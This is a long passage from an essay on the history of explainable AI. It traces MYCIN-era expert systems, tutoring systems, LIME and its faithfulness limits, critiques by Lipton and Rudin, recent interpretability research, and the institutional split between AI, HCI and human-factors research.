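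Teaching was part of MYCIN's background from the start. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in which MYCIN's builders looked back on the project, their working model of an interactive program was SCHOLAR, a tutoring system from 1970. Clancey later built GUIDON, a tutor that used MYCIN's rules. The student asked for patient data and proposed diagnoses, and GUIDON worked backwards through the rules to infer which ones the student was not considering. It kept the medical rules separate from the rules for running the lesson and recorded how strong the evidence was that the student knew a given rule.

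This solved one of the problems Wallis and Shortliffe had complained of, because this type of tutor contains a model of its user. (Mueller and colleagues exclude many other tutoring systems, whose "student models" only tracked which test items a student got right.) It also reversed the direction of explanation, since the program used its own rules to interpret the student's behavior, much as it had used a record of its reasoning to explain its own.

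The tutoring system SHERLOCK taught people to find faults in electronic circuits. In a 1995 test, apprentices with three years' experience trained on it for about 25 hours and then outperformed technicians with ten years or more. Sherrie Gott, who ran the test, credited the realistic scenarios and learning by doing, so the result is only weak evidence about the value of explanations. Research on tutoring systems continued into the recent wave of explainable AI. *Toward XAI for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2019) found that two student traits, curiosity and agreeableness, had a significant effect, and treated this as a step toward explanations personalized for each user.

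### The charge of forgetting

Research on explanation declined when expert systems fell out of favor. Mueller and colleagues call the two decades from the early 1990s to the early 2010s the "Explainability Winter", though some work continued in tutoring, case-based reasoning and systems that reason with probabilities. For a newcomer in 2015, the most relevant papers would have been 25 or 30 years old and about a technology her teachers probably regarded as a dead end.

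In 2019 Mueller and colleagues predicted that the builders of new systems would have to relearn many of the old lessons. The first is that recapping what a system did does not explain it. MYCIN printed its rules, and the new methods display a network's layers or the pixels that influenced its output, which is the same idea applied to something much harder to read. Mueller and colleagues expected that the new systems might struggle to match even the explanations that researchers had judged inadequate in the early 1980s.

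They also thought that justifying one output does not teach a user how the system works in general. Some later evidence supports this distinction. In their 2021 paper on principles of explanation, Mueller and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by co-author Lamia Alam with a simulated diagnosis system. Justifications of single decisions raised people's immediate satisfaction, while accounts of the whole system affected their final judgment of how well they understood it. Alam also found that explanations changed trust and satisfaction only at critical moments, when the system made errors or changed its diagnosis. Designers who show the same form of explanation beside every output, as they usually do with heat maps, take neither finding into account. Mueller and colleagues call it "remarkable" that most proposed systems offer one generic explanation to everybody, when researchers had been asking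 for models of the user since the 1980s.

The 2021 paper restates the prediction as a criticism of recent work, which it says often ignored the insights of more than forty years of human-centered research on explanation in AI, beginning with expert systems and continuing in tutoring. That year, Clancey and Hoffman made the case from tutoring alone in *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that researchers working on tutoring systems had learned a great deal about explanation and uncovered many difficulties that bear directly on explainable AI.

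It is easier to accept that the two periods resemble each other than that researchers forgot the earlier one, because researchers can repeat a mistake they know about. Showing a system's internals is a natural place to start when any readable output is an achievement, and Mueller and colleagues give this as the reason MYCIN's builders did not at first see the missing justifications as a deficiency. They also credit some deep-learning researchers with using contrast well, for example in tests that blank out parts of an image. Some of the older lessons were also unproven. Gregor and Benbasat's 1999 review drew on many experiments, but many of the more ambitious systems were proofs of concept that few people used outside a laboratory. Clancey also has a stake in the claim of neglect, because he wrote much of the work he says the field neglected.

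### Explanations for the builders

Researchers' habit of building explanations for themselves, which Miller and colleagues criticized, is as old as MYCIN. Clancey (2019) told the National Academies panel that the project's members used its explanation system every day to refine their models of disease and diagnosis. The first version was a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and at a weekly meeting the group saw that the same display in English could be useful to a physician. Clancey remembered explanation as an obvious design requirement in the expert-system projects of the 1970s. MYCIN's builders are more cautious in their chapter, warning that it would be misleading to call explanation a primary focus of the original conception.

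Mueller and colleagues suspect that many of these systems were worth more to developers than to their intended users. Taken strictly, the "inmates" argument would therefore count against the same tradition whose neglect Clancey regrets. Favoring developers was fairly harmless at Stanford because builders and users could understand the same explanation. Medical experts had supplied the rules, which concerned gram stains and blood cultures, so a line of English that helped someone find a bug in the program also made sense to a doctor. A heat map that helps a developer does not make sense to users in the same way.

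### What human-factors researchers made of expert systems

Explainable AI could have lost its connection to human factors by forgetting expert systems only if that connection once existed. The best evidence that it did is Woods's 1985 paper, in which he asked AI researchers to judge person and machine together and also closely analyzed the expert system as a consultant. In a typical session with the system he described, the machine determines what data it needs, the user supplies them, the machine offers a solution, and the user may ask for an explanation before accepting or overriding it. Woods called this system hypothetical and left readers to judge how typical it was, but his description closely matches MYCIN's fifteen questions, and the paper repeatedly cites MYCIN's developers.

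The user in this arrangement has two jobs, fetching data for the machine and filtering out its bad solutions. Woods thought the filtering especially badly designed. The user is responsible for the outcome, but overriding the computer may be too risky if the override proves wrong. Some users will then reject everything the machine offers, and others will stop deciding for themselves. Woods said very little was known about how well people can tell correct from incorrect machine solutions, or how this changes with their expertise and with the type and depth of explanation. This is the question of appropriate reliance, which Woods put to AI researchers thirty years before the new wave.

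He also reported that some developers left explanations out because they feared that a series of rule traces would give competitors enough information to build a similar product.

The two sides disagreed about why physicians did not adopt such programs. MYCIN's builders could point to their survey of 200 physicians, who considered good explanations the most important requirement for an acceptable program. A ranking that Moore and Swartout cited put explaining decisions first among 15 desirable abilities and never making a wrong diagnosis fourteenth. Woods attributed users' reluctance to a design that left the machine in control. MYCIN's history suggests a third possibility, that the program was impractical to use. There were no terminals on the wards and no patient databases, so someone had to type in all the data. A consultation took 20 minutes, and better explanations would not have shortened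 it.

The two fields had some contact in both directions. Shortliffe's group adapted ONCOCIN, a later program that advised on cancer treatment, so that it criticized a plan the physician had already made and explained any disagreement. Woods cited this work as a step toward the kind of advice he wanted, and Miller proposed something similar in 2023 as a new direction for explainable AI. At NASA, Malin, Schreckenghost and Woods evaluated the agency's intelligent systems for managing equipment faults, and in 1991 they recommended a way to make designing the human-computer interaction part of designing the system.

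Woods also worked with Emilie Roth and Kevin Bennett on a workplace study of technicians using a diagnostic program. *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) reported the study in the *International Journal of Man-Machine Studies*. AI researchers knew that journal, which had published the ONCOCIN paper on criticizing physicians' plans four years earlier. Yet Mueller and colleagues leave the study out of their long list of references for the first generation of expert systems, though they had good reason to include it. The omission is a small sign that even sympathetic historians tell the story of expert systems mainly from the AI side.

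MYCIN's builders listed the fields they hoped would take up explanation as computer science, education, psychology, linguistics and philosophy, along with the areas where people might apply the programs, but they left out human factors. An explainable-AI researcher who had read everything they wrote would have learned about user models and the reasons behind rules, but little about staying alert through a long shift or taking over from a machine in seconds, because a physician at a terminal does neither. Forgetting expert systems can therefore explain why those earlier lessons were lost, but only a small part of why explainable AI developed apart from research on supervisory control.

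### Rules that nobody wrote

Defenders of the newer research have a good reply to the charge that it forgot the lessons of expert systems, and much of that reply comes from Mica Endsley, Clancey's fellow panelist. MYCIN could show the rules it had used because people had written them. In *Explainable and Transparent AI*, Endsley (2019) noted that learning algorithms have no rules to provide, and that updates may change how a system works every month or even every day, so training its users once is not enough.

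Endsley somewhat weakened the reply by adding that rules can be extracted from a learned system, as she and a colleague named Huang had reported in 1997. Suppose that someone extracts a rule from a network trained on hospital records, and that it links the San Joaquin Valley to fungal infection. As with MYCIN, the physician can read the association but has no reason for it. Her position is worse in one respect, because MYCIN's builders could ask the expert who had given them a rule, but no expert supplied this one. Clancey's distinction between a rule and its support is more useful here than it was in the 1980s, even though his way of representing the support depended on having experts to consult.

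Clancey answered the objection more broadly. He argued that neural networks had not made the older models obsolete, just as statistics does not remove the need for causal theories in medicine, and he expected learned components to be only a small part of most automated systems. He wrote this in 2019, and learned models have since taken over much more of the work. His example of the Maps program on his iPhone has held up better. The program would recommend a change of route but could not show him afterwards how much time the change had saved, so he did not know whether to trust its next recommendation. Showing him the saving would have meant comparing two travel times, whatever method had picked the route.

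## The case that learned models were a new problem

Clancey's Maps program is easy to check, because anyone can compare two travel times. The network that reads chest X-rays is harder to check, because it may be responding to the lung or to the metal letter in the corner of the film, and nobody can find out which by watching a doctor at work. The best defense of the AI researchers who started with algorithms is that someone had to discover what such models compute before anyone could explain it to a user, and that human-factors science had no method for this.

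### A function nobody wrote

A trained network produces a score by combining a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, with its weights. Its calculation can be recorded step by step, as MYCIN's reasoning could, but the record consists of millions of multiplications with no obvious meaning. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), Preece, Harborne and colleagues saw "no prospect" of intelligible reasoning traces at the level of artificial neurons.

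Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, compared explanation to compression that loses detail. People can take in only so much, so an explanation of a larger model has to leave out more. If a reader can manage ten facts, each fact has to cover 100,000 weights in a network with a million weights, and 100 million in a network with a billion. Reading the training data is hardly easier. Sarkar calculated that fifty people would need nearly 300 eight-hour days to check the labels on the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, at 30 seconds a picture.

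Human-factors researchers knew how to find out what an operator notices, how much work a display creates and when the operator takes over. They could usually learn what the machine was doing from the engineers who had designed it. Chen and colleagues wanted a display to show why an agent is acting as it is, but a designer cannot show this for a learned model without a way to find out the reason. Researchers had worked on this problem before 2015. Endsley had done early work on extracting rules, and in 1996 the computer scientists Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published a way to turn neural networks into decision trees. The problem became pressing when networks became accurate enough for people to want to use them.

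### How LIME approximates a model

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed one of the best-known methods for this problem, LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME works on any classifier because it only needs to run the model, without access to its weights. It explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the complicated one around that input. This can work because a function too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply close to one input, as a winding road looks straight over a few meters.

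For an input x and a model f, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how far g departs from f near x. The function πₓ sets how quickly a point's weight falls with its distance from x, and Ω penalizes complexity, for example by ruling out any g with more than ten terms.

Suppose a developer wants to know why her network gave an X-ray a score of 0.91 for a collapsed lung. LIME first perturbs the image by dividing it into patches of similar pixels and making copies with some patches grayed out. A real run would use many patches and thousands of copies, but this example uses only two patches, the upper right lung and the metal letter. LIME then queries the network on each copy and records the score. Next it weights the copies so that those closest to the original count most. Ribeiro and colleagues used the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from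 the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls. In this example, each hidden patch halves the weight.

| Lung patch | Metal letter | Network's score | Weight | Simple model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | shown | 0.91 | 1 | 0.96 |
| shown | hidden | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| hidden | shown | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| hidden | hidden | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The fourth step is to fit a simple model, in this case a constant plus one number for each visible patch. The best fit, meaning the one with the smallest weighted squared error, is

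score ≈ 0.30 + 0.20 (if the lung is shown) + 0.46 (if the letter is shown)

Finally, the developer reads the coefficients. The letter has more than twice the influence of the lung, so she has reason to suspect that the network has learned to recognize hospitals.

Faithfulness in this example means how closely the last column matches the network's scores, with the most weight on the rows nearest the original picture. The weighted squared error is 0.0225. Swapping the two coefficients, so that the lung gets 0.46 and the letter gets 0.20, quadruples the error to 0.09. The developer can tell that the swapped version is less faithful without showing either explanation to a doctor.

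Even the best fit is only approximate. Hiding the letter alone lowers the network's score by 0.31, while the fit gives 0.46, and hiding the lung alone lowers it by 0.05, while the fit gives 0.20. The network can get most of its score from either patch, and a sum of separate effects cannot represent that overlap. SHAP, applied to the same four scores with the fully hidden picture as its baseline, would give the letter 0.535 and the lung 0.275. Both methods rank the patches correctly, and each set of numbers is right by its method's own definition, but a user who sees 0.20 for the lung in one tool and 0.275 in another has no obvious way to choose between them. The gap can be much wider with real models. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2023), in a blog post about a talk by the machine-learning theorist Ulrike von Luxburg, reported that such techniques give very different explanations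 of the same prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged other limits. If a model calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, no list of patches can explain the decision. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no simple model that is faithful to it, although LIME can estimate its own error and report it to the user. They considered the method fairly robust to the randomness of its sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations that users should not overlook. LIME was also slow, taking about ten minutes to explain one output of Inception, Google's image network. A developer looking for faults could wait that long, but the drone's operator would get her explanation at about the time the supplies were due to land.

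### Why a pleasing explanation can be worse than none

If the developer showed both versions of the X-ray explanation to a group of doctors, many would probably prefer the swapped one, because it attributes the score to the lung, where a doctor would look. A researcher who chose explanations by popularity would then pick the one with four times the error. A doctor who saw that explanation would believe that the network had used the lung, so she would have less reason to check the score than a doctor who was given no explanation and knew she was relying on the score alone.

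This is the main argument for putting faithfulness before user tests, and some machine-learning researchers made it early. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) distinguished descriptive explanations from persuasive ones and warned that researchers who optimize for what people prefer may build human biases into their explanations. Some evidence suggests that people are poor judges of explanations. In experiments for *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. Mueller and colleagues share this worry, but a human-factors experiment that measures how well operators use a display will not reveal why a network produced its score.

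Measuring faithfulness is harder than the X-ray example suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on classifiers that used at most ten words to judge a book or film review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. The test was sound and involved no human participants, but it was possible only because the classifiers were simple enough to read. Finding the right words is also easier than giving them the right weights. According to Hullman, von Luxburg made a similar point about theory. Researchers can prove that methods like SHAP work in simple settings where people have little need for an explanation, but those guarantees are of little use for deep networks with many inputs.

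### When tests without people are enough

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sets out three levels of evaluation. In the most demanding, called application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanation, and the researcher measures whether the explanation helps them catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted to measure, as a baseline, how much an explanation written by a human expert would help.

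A human-grounded test uses real people and a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The researcher can recruit ordinary people, which costs less than hiring doctors. A functionally grounded test involves no people. The researcher picks a measurable stand-in for an explanation's quality, such as how few terms it contains, and shows that a new method does better on that measure.

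Doshi-Velez and Kim thought tests without people were most appropriate when earlier experiments with people had validated the type of model or the measure. They also accepted such tests when a method was not yet mature, or when an experiment on people would be unethical. They recognized that machine-learning researchers may lack the time, money and ethical approval that experiments with people require. But they called human evaluation "essential" and asked researchers to match the test to the claim.

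These conditions provide the strongest defense of the algorithm-first approach, but they also limit that defense. LIME was a new method in 2016, so it made sense to begin with computed tests. However, someone still has to show that a stand-in measure predicts how well people do, and Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the choice of stand-ins for real applications as an open problem. Without human experiments, researchers' agreement is the only basis for calling a short explanation good.

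Ribeiro and colleagues did test their explanations on people. They trained two classifiers to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first scored higher than the second on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on a new collection of religious and atheist websites (57.3% against 69.0%). It had learned accidental features of the data, such as the word "Posting", which appeared almost only in the atheist examples. Workers on Mechanical Turk, who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning, could usually pick the better classifier from the explanations. In a second experiment, other workers marked words they thought a classifier should ignore, and after three short rounds the resulting classifiers did much better on the websites.

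The best-known experiment used 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. Ten students trusted it at first. After all the students saw explanations that highlighted the snow, three trusted it, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The students discovered a hidden fault, which is impressive, but the classifier was always bad, so any explanation that made people suspicious would have done well. A test of appropriate reliance would also need a good classifier, to check whether people keep trusting it when they should.

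Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed that the best kind of explanation might depend on the user's available time and expertise, both familiar concerns in human factors. They cited psychologists and studies of human-computer interaction, but nothing on operators who supervise automation, and this omission weakens one of their examples. They listed aircraft collision avoidance among the systems that need no explanation because they work "without human intervention". On most airliners the system issues an instruction to climb or descend, and the pilots decide whether to follow it. Over Überlingen in 2002, one crew followed a controller's contrary instruction, and their aircraft collided with another, killing 71 people. An explanation might not have helped in the seconds available, but a human-factors researcher would have included the pilots in the description.

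### Developers as users

The defense is much stronger if explanations are not meant for users such as doctors or pilots. Preece and colleagues divided the people interested in explainable AI into four communities. Developers want to test and debug their applications, and theorists want to understand how neural networks work. Ethicists, a group that includes lawyers and policy-makers, want assurance that a system is fair and accountable. Users need to decide whether to act on an output, or to justify having acted.

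On this account, a developer who uses LIME to find the metal letter is a legitimate recipient of an explanation, with her own use for it. Preece and colleagues connected the division to software engineering, where verification means checking that engineers built the system right and validation means checking that they built the right system. They thought developers and theorists mostly wanted verification, while users and ethicists mostly wanted validation. Martens and colleagues noted that these needs can also conflict, as when auditors demand formal documentation that is at odds with the simplicity users want and the efficiency developers want.

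Preece and colleagues still emphasized users, whom they called the most influential of the four communities and also the one "barely represented in the literature". They predicted that failing to satisfy users would be the most likely cause of another collapse in AI funding. They suggested combining several layers in one explanation. For a system that identifies gorillas in wildlife photographs, the developer would see which pixels mattered, and a user could see that these pixels showed recognizable features of a gorilla. Further examples would assure everyone that the system does not label people as gorillas. The researchers also warned that a detailed view of the model's workings could overwhelm people, citing a 2018 experiment on command-and-control decisions from the journal *Human Factors*. The two fields therefore had some contact, at least among researchers with military funding.

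### Dissent from within machine learning

Some of the sharpest objections to this research came from machine-learning researchers. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that papers often claimed to make models interpretable without defining the word. After reading the literature, he concluded that the term had no clear meaning, rather than one that everyone shared but nobody had written down. Researchers wanted interpretability for trust, clues about causes, models that would work in new conditions, useful information and fairness, and a method that serves one of these aims may not serve another.

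Lipton also divided transparency into three properties: whether a person could work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time, whether each part has an intuitive meaning, and whether researchers understand the training procedure well enough to know that it will succeed. A decision tree with thousands of branches fails the first test, while a very small neural network might pass it. He thought explanations produced after the fact could be useful, but warned that optimizing them to satisfy people could produce "misleading but plausible explanations".

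An example that Lipton took from a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and others shows why faithfulness is not enough. A model of pneumonia patients learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals treated asthma patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would endanger these patients by treating them less aggressively. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would show only that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and a reader would have to know how hospitals treat asthma patients to recognize the danger. Lipton argued that better algorithms and experiments cannot make up for a badly formulated problem. This counts against building the algorithms first and deciding later what they are for.

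In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejected the need for explanations of black-box models in many applications. She argued that any such explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user cannot tell whether her case is in the other 10%. Ribeiro and colleagues had accepted much of this premise, so they aimed only for explanations that were faithful to the model close to one case.

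A second argument is that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produces them. Suppose a program predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal record but not race. Since race is correlated with both in the data, a simple model that uses race could reproduce many of the predictions. Explaining the program with that model would lead to the false conclusion that it predicts an arrest because the person is Black. Rudin thought ProPublica's journalists had made this mistake when they analyzed COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use.

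Rudin recommended models simple enough to read from the start. Three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predicted arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, about 73% of forms will contain an error. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Readable results helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy far more than changing algorithms did.

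Rudin's evidence is strongest for data in tables with meaningful columns, so researchers may have created the problem themselves by choosing black boxes for parole and credit decisions. The case for a new problem is stronger for the X-ray and the drone. Rudin conceded that deep learning had brought major gains in computer vision, though she thought researchers could build some interpretability into those models too. MYCIN showed that even a readable model may not meet its users' needs.

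### Research on model internals, 2025–2026

By 2026 Rudin had joined a group of researchers who accepted that no one knows how to build readable versions of many modern systems, including large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) still preferred readable models where feasible, but acknowledged that after-the-fact methods are often the only tools available for other systems.

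Much current research, called mechanistic interpretability, tries to find out what happens inside such a model. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys methods for describing the model's parts in words. In a typical method, researchers collect the passages of text that most strongly activate one artificial neuron, and a second language model describes what they have in common, such as "legal clauses". Researchers then test the description by having a language model use it to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to each word of a text, and scoring how well the predictions match the real responses. When researchers applied this to GPT-2 XL, an older language model, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more out of 1, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Newer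 methods, called sparse autoencoders, are meant to separate these into cleaner features, though in one 2025 study they did worse than a simpler technique.

The defense of this research is that users can prefer an explanation that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. That argument was available when LIME was published in 2016, but language models now provide a better example. They can write fluent reasons for their answers, and Feldhus and Kopf report that such explanations are more plausible than those from other methods but come with no guarantee of faithfulness. A researcher who only asked users which explanation they liked would have little reason to look inside the model.

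The research mainly serves experts who want to debug models or understand them scientifically, and Feldhus and Kopf say that human evaluation is less common in it than elsewhere. When people take part, they judge whether a description is correct, readable or plausible, or whether a feature has a single meaning. None of the human measures in the survey tests whether the descriptions help developers find faults sooner. The research therefore draws little on studies of its own users, even though they are colleagues who would be easy to recruit. The 2020 finding that data scientists often misused interpretability tools is a reason to doubt that experts can do without such studies.

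Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticized methods that claim to be useful to somebody, and largely exempted work whose main goal is scientific understanding. The exemption is reasonable, since a biologist does not have to show that describing a cell helps a patient. For the rest of explainable AI, they used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed new methods and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included user studies. They also considered the argument that methods can come before theory, as they did in deep learning. They replied that deep-learning researchers could see accuracy rising, while explanation researchers have no comparable signal of progress.

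A small survey in the same paper suggests that faithfulness protects users less than the defense requires. Of 34 researchers and practitioners who had experience with explanation methods, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% either did not test faithfulness or assumed it. They chose methods more often for ease of use or popularity than for the rigor of the research behind them. About three-quarters still found the methods at least moderately helpful, which may be true for debugging, where a false clue wastes only a few hours.

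### The end user in DARPA's program

This defense is harder to apply to DARPA's explainable-AI program, which was aimed at end users who depend on an AI system's decisions, so its projects could not justify an explanation by pointing out that developers liked it. Preece and colleagues' argument for developers covers much of the wider field, but not the work that DARPA funded for operators and analysts. The argument that someone must first find out what the model computes does apply to that work, since end users need true explanations as much as developers do. But it only justifies doing that step first, and the program was supposed to reach the user within about four years.

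Rudin doubted the program's assumption that more accurate methods are harder to explain. The program's announcement included a chart of this trade-off, and she objected that it had no units and was not based on data. If DARPA accepted the trade-off too readily, some teams may have spent their time explaining black boxes when a readable model would have served the user better.

The LIME paper, which was not a product of the program, has the same gap between the users it promised to help and the people it tested. Ribeiro and colleagues opened with a doctor who sees a prediction of flu and the symptoms for and against it. They wrote that it "is clear" that such explanations put her in a much better position to decide. They tested Mechanical Turk workers and machine-learning students, but no doctors. Their references include one study of trust in automation, cited for the idea that explanations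 and warnings of likely failure can increase acceptance and trust. Researchers in that field had spent decades studying a harder problem, when people accept advice from a machine that they should reject.

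## The case that separate professions and incentives kept the fields apart

On the structural account, the fields stayed apart because AI and human-factors researchers trained in different departments, had different funders and earned promotion for different kinds of work. Ribeiro and colleagues could have read more about trust in automation, since any good university library had the main papers, but little in a computer scientist's working life would have led them to do so. On this account, neither side's attitude is to blame, because the fields would have stayed apart even if everyone in them had been curious about the other.

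### How human-computer interaction left human factors

An AI researcher who wanted advice about people would probably have asked someone in human-computer interaction (HCI), a field that was close to human factors until the mid-1980s. In 1983, more than 1,000 people attended the first CHI conference, now HCI's main annual meeting. The Human Factors Society co-sponsored it and contributed the program chair, and the conference still has the subtitle "Human Factors in Computing Systems". But the society did not co-sponsor it again, and its members stopped serving on the program committee. Most HCI researchers who had published in *Human Factors* moved to CHI and to their own journal, which started in 1985.

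Human factors and HCI had come to study different people. Human-factors researchers mostly worked on systems for armed forces, aviation and telephone companies, whose staff used whatever equipment their employer bought. HCI researchers, many of them psychologists at computer companies, studied people who could choose what to use. A reservation clerk has to use the airline's booking system all day, while a traveler who finds the airline's website confusing can go elsewhere. HCI researchers therefore cared most about a person's first experience of a program. In *Building Effective & Ergonomic Human-AI Interaction*, a lecture on whether the two fields can work together again, Mark Chignell still contrasted the "operator" of human factors with the "user" of HCI.

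Human-factors and HCI researchers also used different methods. According to Grudin (2009) in *AI and HCI*, human-factors researchers typically trained participants and then ran controlled experiments to find small but statistically significant effects. HCI researchers usually watched a small group try an interface and looked for major problems. Both approaches make sense, because saving half a second per call is worth a lot to a telephone company that handles millions of calls but hardly matters to someone choosing a word processor.

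After Apple's Macintosh succeeded in 1985, computer scientists joined HCI in large numbers, because ordinary machines had become powerful enough to run graphical interfaces. In the 1990s many computer science departments added HCI to their core courses and hired people to teach it. Human-factors researchers mostly stayed in engineering and psychology departments and in military and industrial laboratories.

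### Alternating seasons

Jonathan Grudin had worked as an HCI specialist inside AI groups at MIT, Microsoft and elsewhere, and was puzzled that the two fields had so little to do with each other. He argued that they competed for the same money and students, so HCI did well when AI did badly. Around 1960, after early AI programs disappointed, the managers of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory looked for other uses for their enormous computers. They gave access to a graduate student, Ivan Sutherland, who built Sketchpad, an early drawing program with the first graphical interface. AI funding soared in the 1960s and collapsed in the mid-1970s, when HCI laboratories formed at Xerox, IBM, Bell Labs and elsewhere.

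AI grew rapidly again in the 1980s after Japan announced an ambitious AI program. By 1988 DARPA was spending about $400 million a year, in 2009 dollars, on a single AI initiative. The initiative ended without producing the self-driving vehicle, pilot's assistant or battle-management system that its researchers had promised. Attendance at AAAI, the main American AI conference, fell from at least 4,000 in 1988 to under 2,000 in 1991, and the field of human-computer interaction (HCI) grew.

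AI and HCI sometimes competed directly. MCC, a research consortium of American companies, turned down some HCI projects because they did not promise a tenfold gain in productivity. AI researchers in the 1980s regularly predicted that people would soon talk to their computers, which made research on menus and screen layouts look pointless. When DARPA's money ran out, AI researchers quietly persuaded a program manager at the National Science Foundation to give them much of a budget meant for software that helps people work together. His superior was dismayed when this came out. Some of this account comes from Grudin's conversations and his own career, so it is partly testimony.

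His history is about the CHI side of HCI, but its brief passages on human factors are the most relevant here. In the 1980s governments were both the main funders of AI research and the main customers for its products. The staff who received those products had little say in the choice, and they were the people human-factors researchers studied. The American and British governments paid for considerable work on the human factors of speech systems and expert systems. This probably helps to explain why human-factors researchers such as Woods and Roth were analyzing expert systems at the time, and why their work appeared in the same journal as that of MYCIN's builders.

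This contact did not continue after the funding ended. The first Intelligent User Interfaces conference, in 1993, attracted many human-factors researchers, which Grudin attributed to government investment. When the conference resumed in 1997, it had moved away from human factors and toward AI.

A machine-learning researcher who wanted help with a heat map in 2016 was therefore more likely to have an HCI colleague nearby than a human-factors one. The colleague might have suggested showing the map to five doctors to see where they got confused. That is good advice, but it is unlikely to reveal how a doctor uses the map six hours into a night shift. This is an inference from where the departments were, since nobody seems to have counted who talked to whom. It fits a remark by Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2026), in *Rethinking HCI Education for the Era of AI*, that safety and human error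 are traditional topics of human-factors courses and less common in HCI courses. They want HCI teachers to cover these topics, and they think HCI has been in another winter during the present AI boom, as Grudin's pattern would predict.

### What algorithm researchers asked for

Marc Steinberg, whose job at the Office of Naval Research put him between machine-learning researchers and human-factors specialists, told the 2019 National Academies panel that engineers and computer scientists had become substantially more interested in "the human element." But they wanted "turn-key" models that would predict human behavior in a particular setting, models of people's internal states, and guidance they could put straight into an algorithm. Human-factors researchers, psychologists and neuroscientists often had no simple answer for them.

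The developer of the supply drone might want such a model to take the display, the battery level and the number of other drones on the screen, and return the probability that the operator will take over within ten seconds. She could then train the network to offer an explanation only when it would change what the operator does. A human-factors researcher could point her to the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, in which seeing an agent's reasoning helped operators reject its bad advice. But that experiment used one set of displays and one simulated mission, and nobody knows how large the effect would be for her drone.

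Ready-made models of people existed for narrower purposes. In 1980 Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published one that predicted how long an expert would take to do a routine computer task, mostly by adding up the time for the keystrokes. It proved most useful for repetitive work, such as that of telephone operators, but it could not predict whether a person would believe a machine.

Steinberg also found a mismatch in methods. Human-factors specialists had developed theirs for systems that must almost never fail, and he called these methods expensive and difficult to apply. Many AI projects move fast and need lighter methods. The slides for his talk, *Explainable AI, Transparency, and Human Machine Teaming* (Steinberg, 2019), list four separate communities: researchers on algorithms and devices, human factors, HCI, and human-robot interaction. He said no integrated community yet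 existed to provide methods between the two extremes. He gave no cost figures or examples, so this is the judgment of one well-placed official.

### Overlooked by other fields too

Gudela Grote made a related argument in *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* (*Ergonomics*, 2023). She wrote that human-factors researchers often describe automation in terms general enough for any highly automated system, and that this is "possibly" why AI researchers have not noticed their work. Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, for example, applies equally well to drones, chemical plants and seabed robots. This generality is a strength, but someone searching for work on explaining neural networks may never find the theory.

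People outside AI also overlooked human-factors research. Management researchers have recently been debating whether companies should use AI to replace workers or to help them. Grote observed that they often made little reference to decades of human-factors research on this question, which specialists call function allocation. When personnel departments began using AI to filter job applicants, they struggled to keep bias out of the results, usually without help from human-factors experts. Grote thought that explainable-AI researchers, too, seemed to be reinventing the concepts of mental models, supervisory control and situation awareness.

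If she is right, explainable AI is one case of a wider pattern, and an explanation that applies only to AI researchers is incomplete. But she chose her examples as a critic and did not count how often each field cites human factors. She also said that human factors has had particularly little influence on AI compared with other kinds of automation. General writing can't fully explain that, because engineers of other automated systems had the same writing to work with. Those engineers may have more easily seen that it applied to them because they already called their products "automation", but something about AI research probably added to the gap.

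### The price of a study

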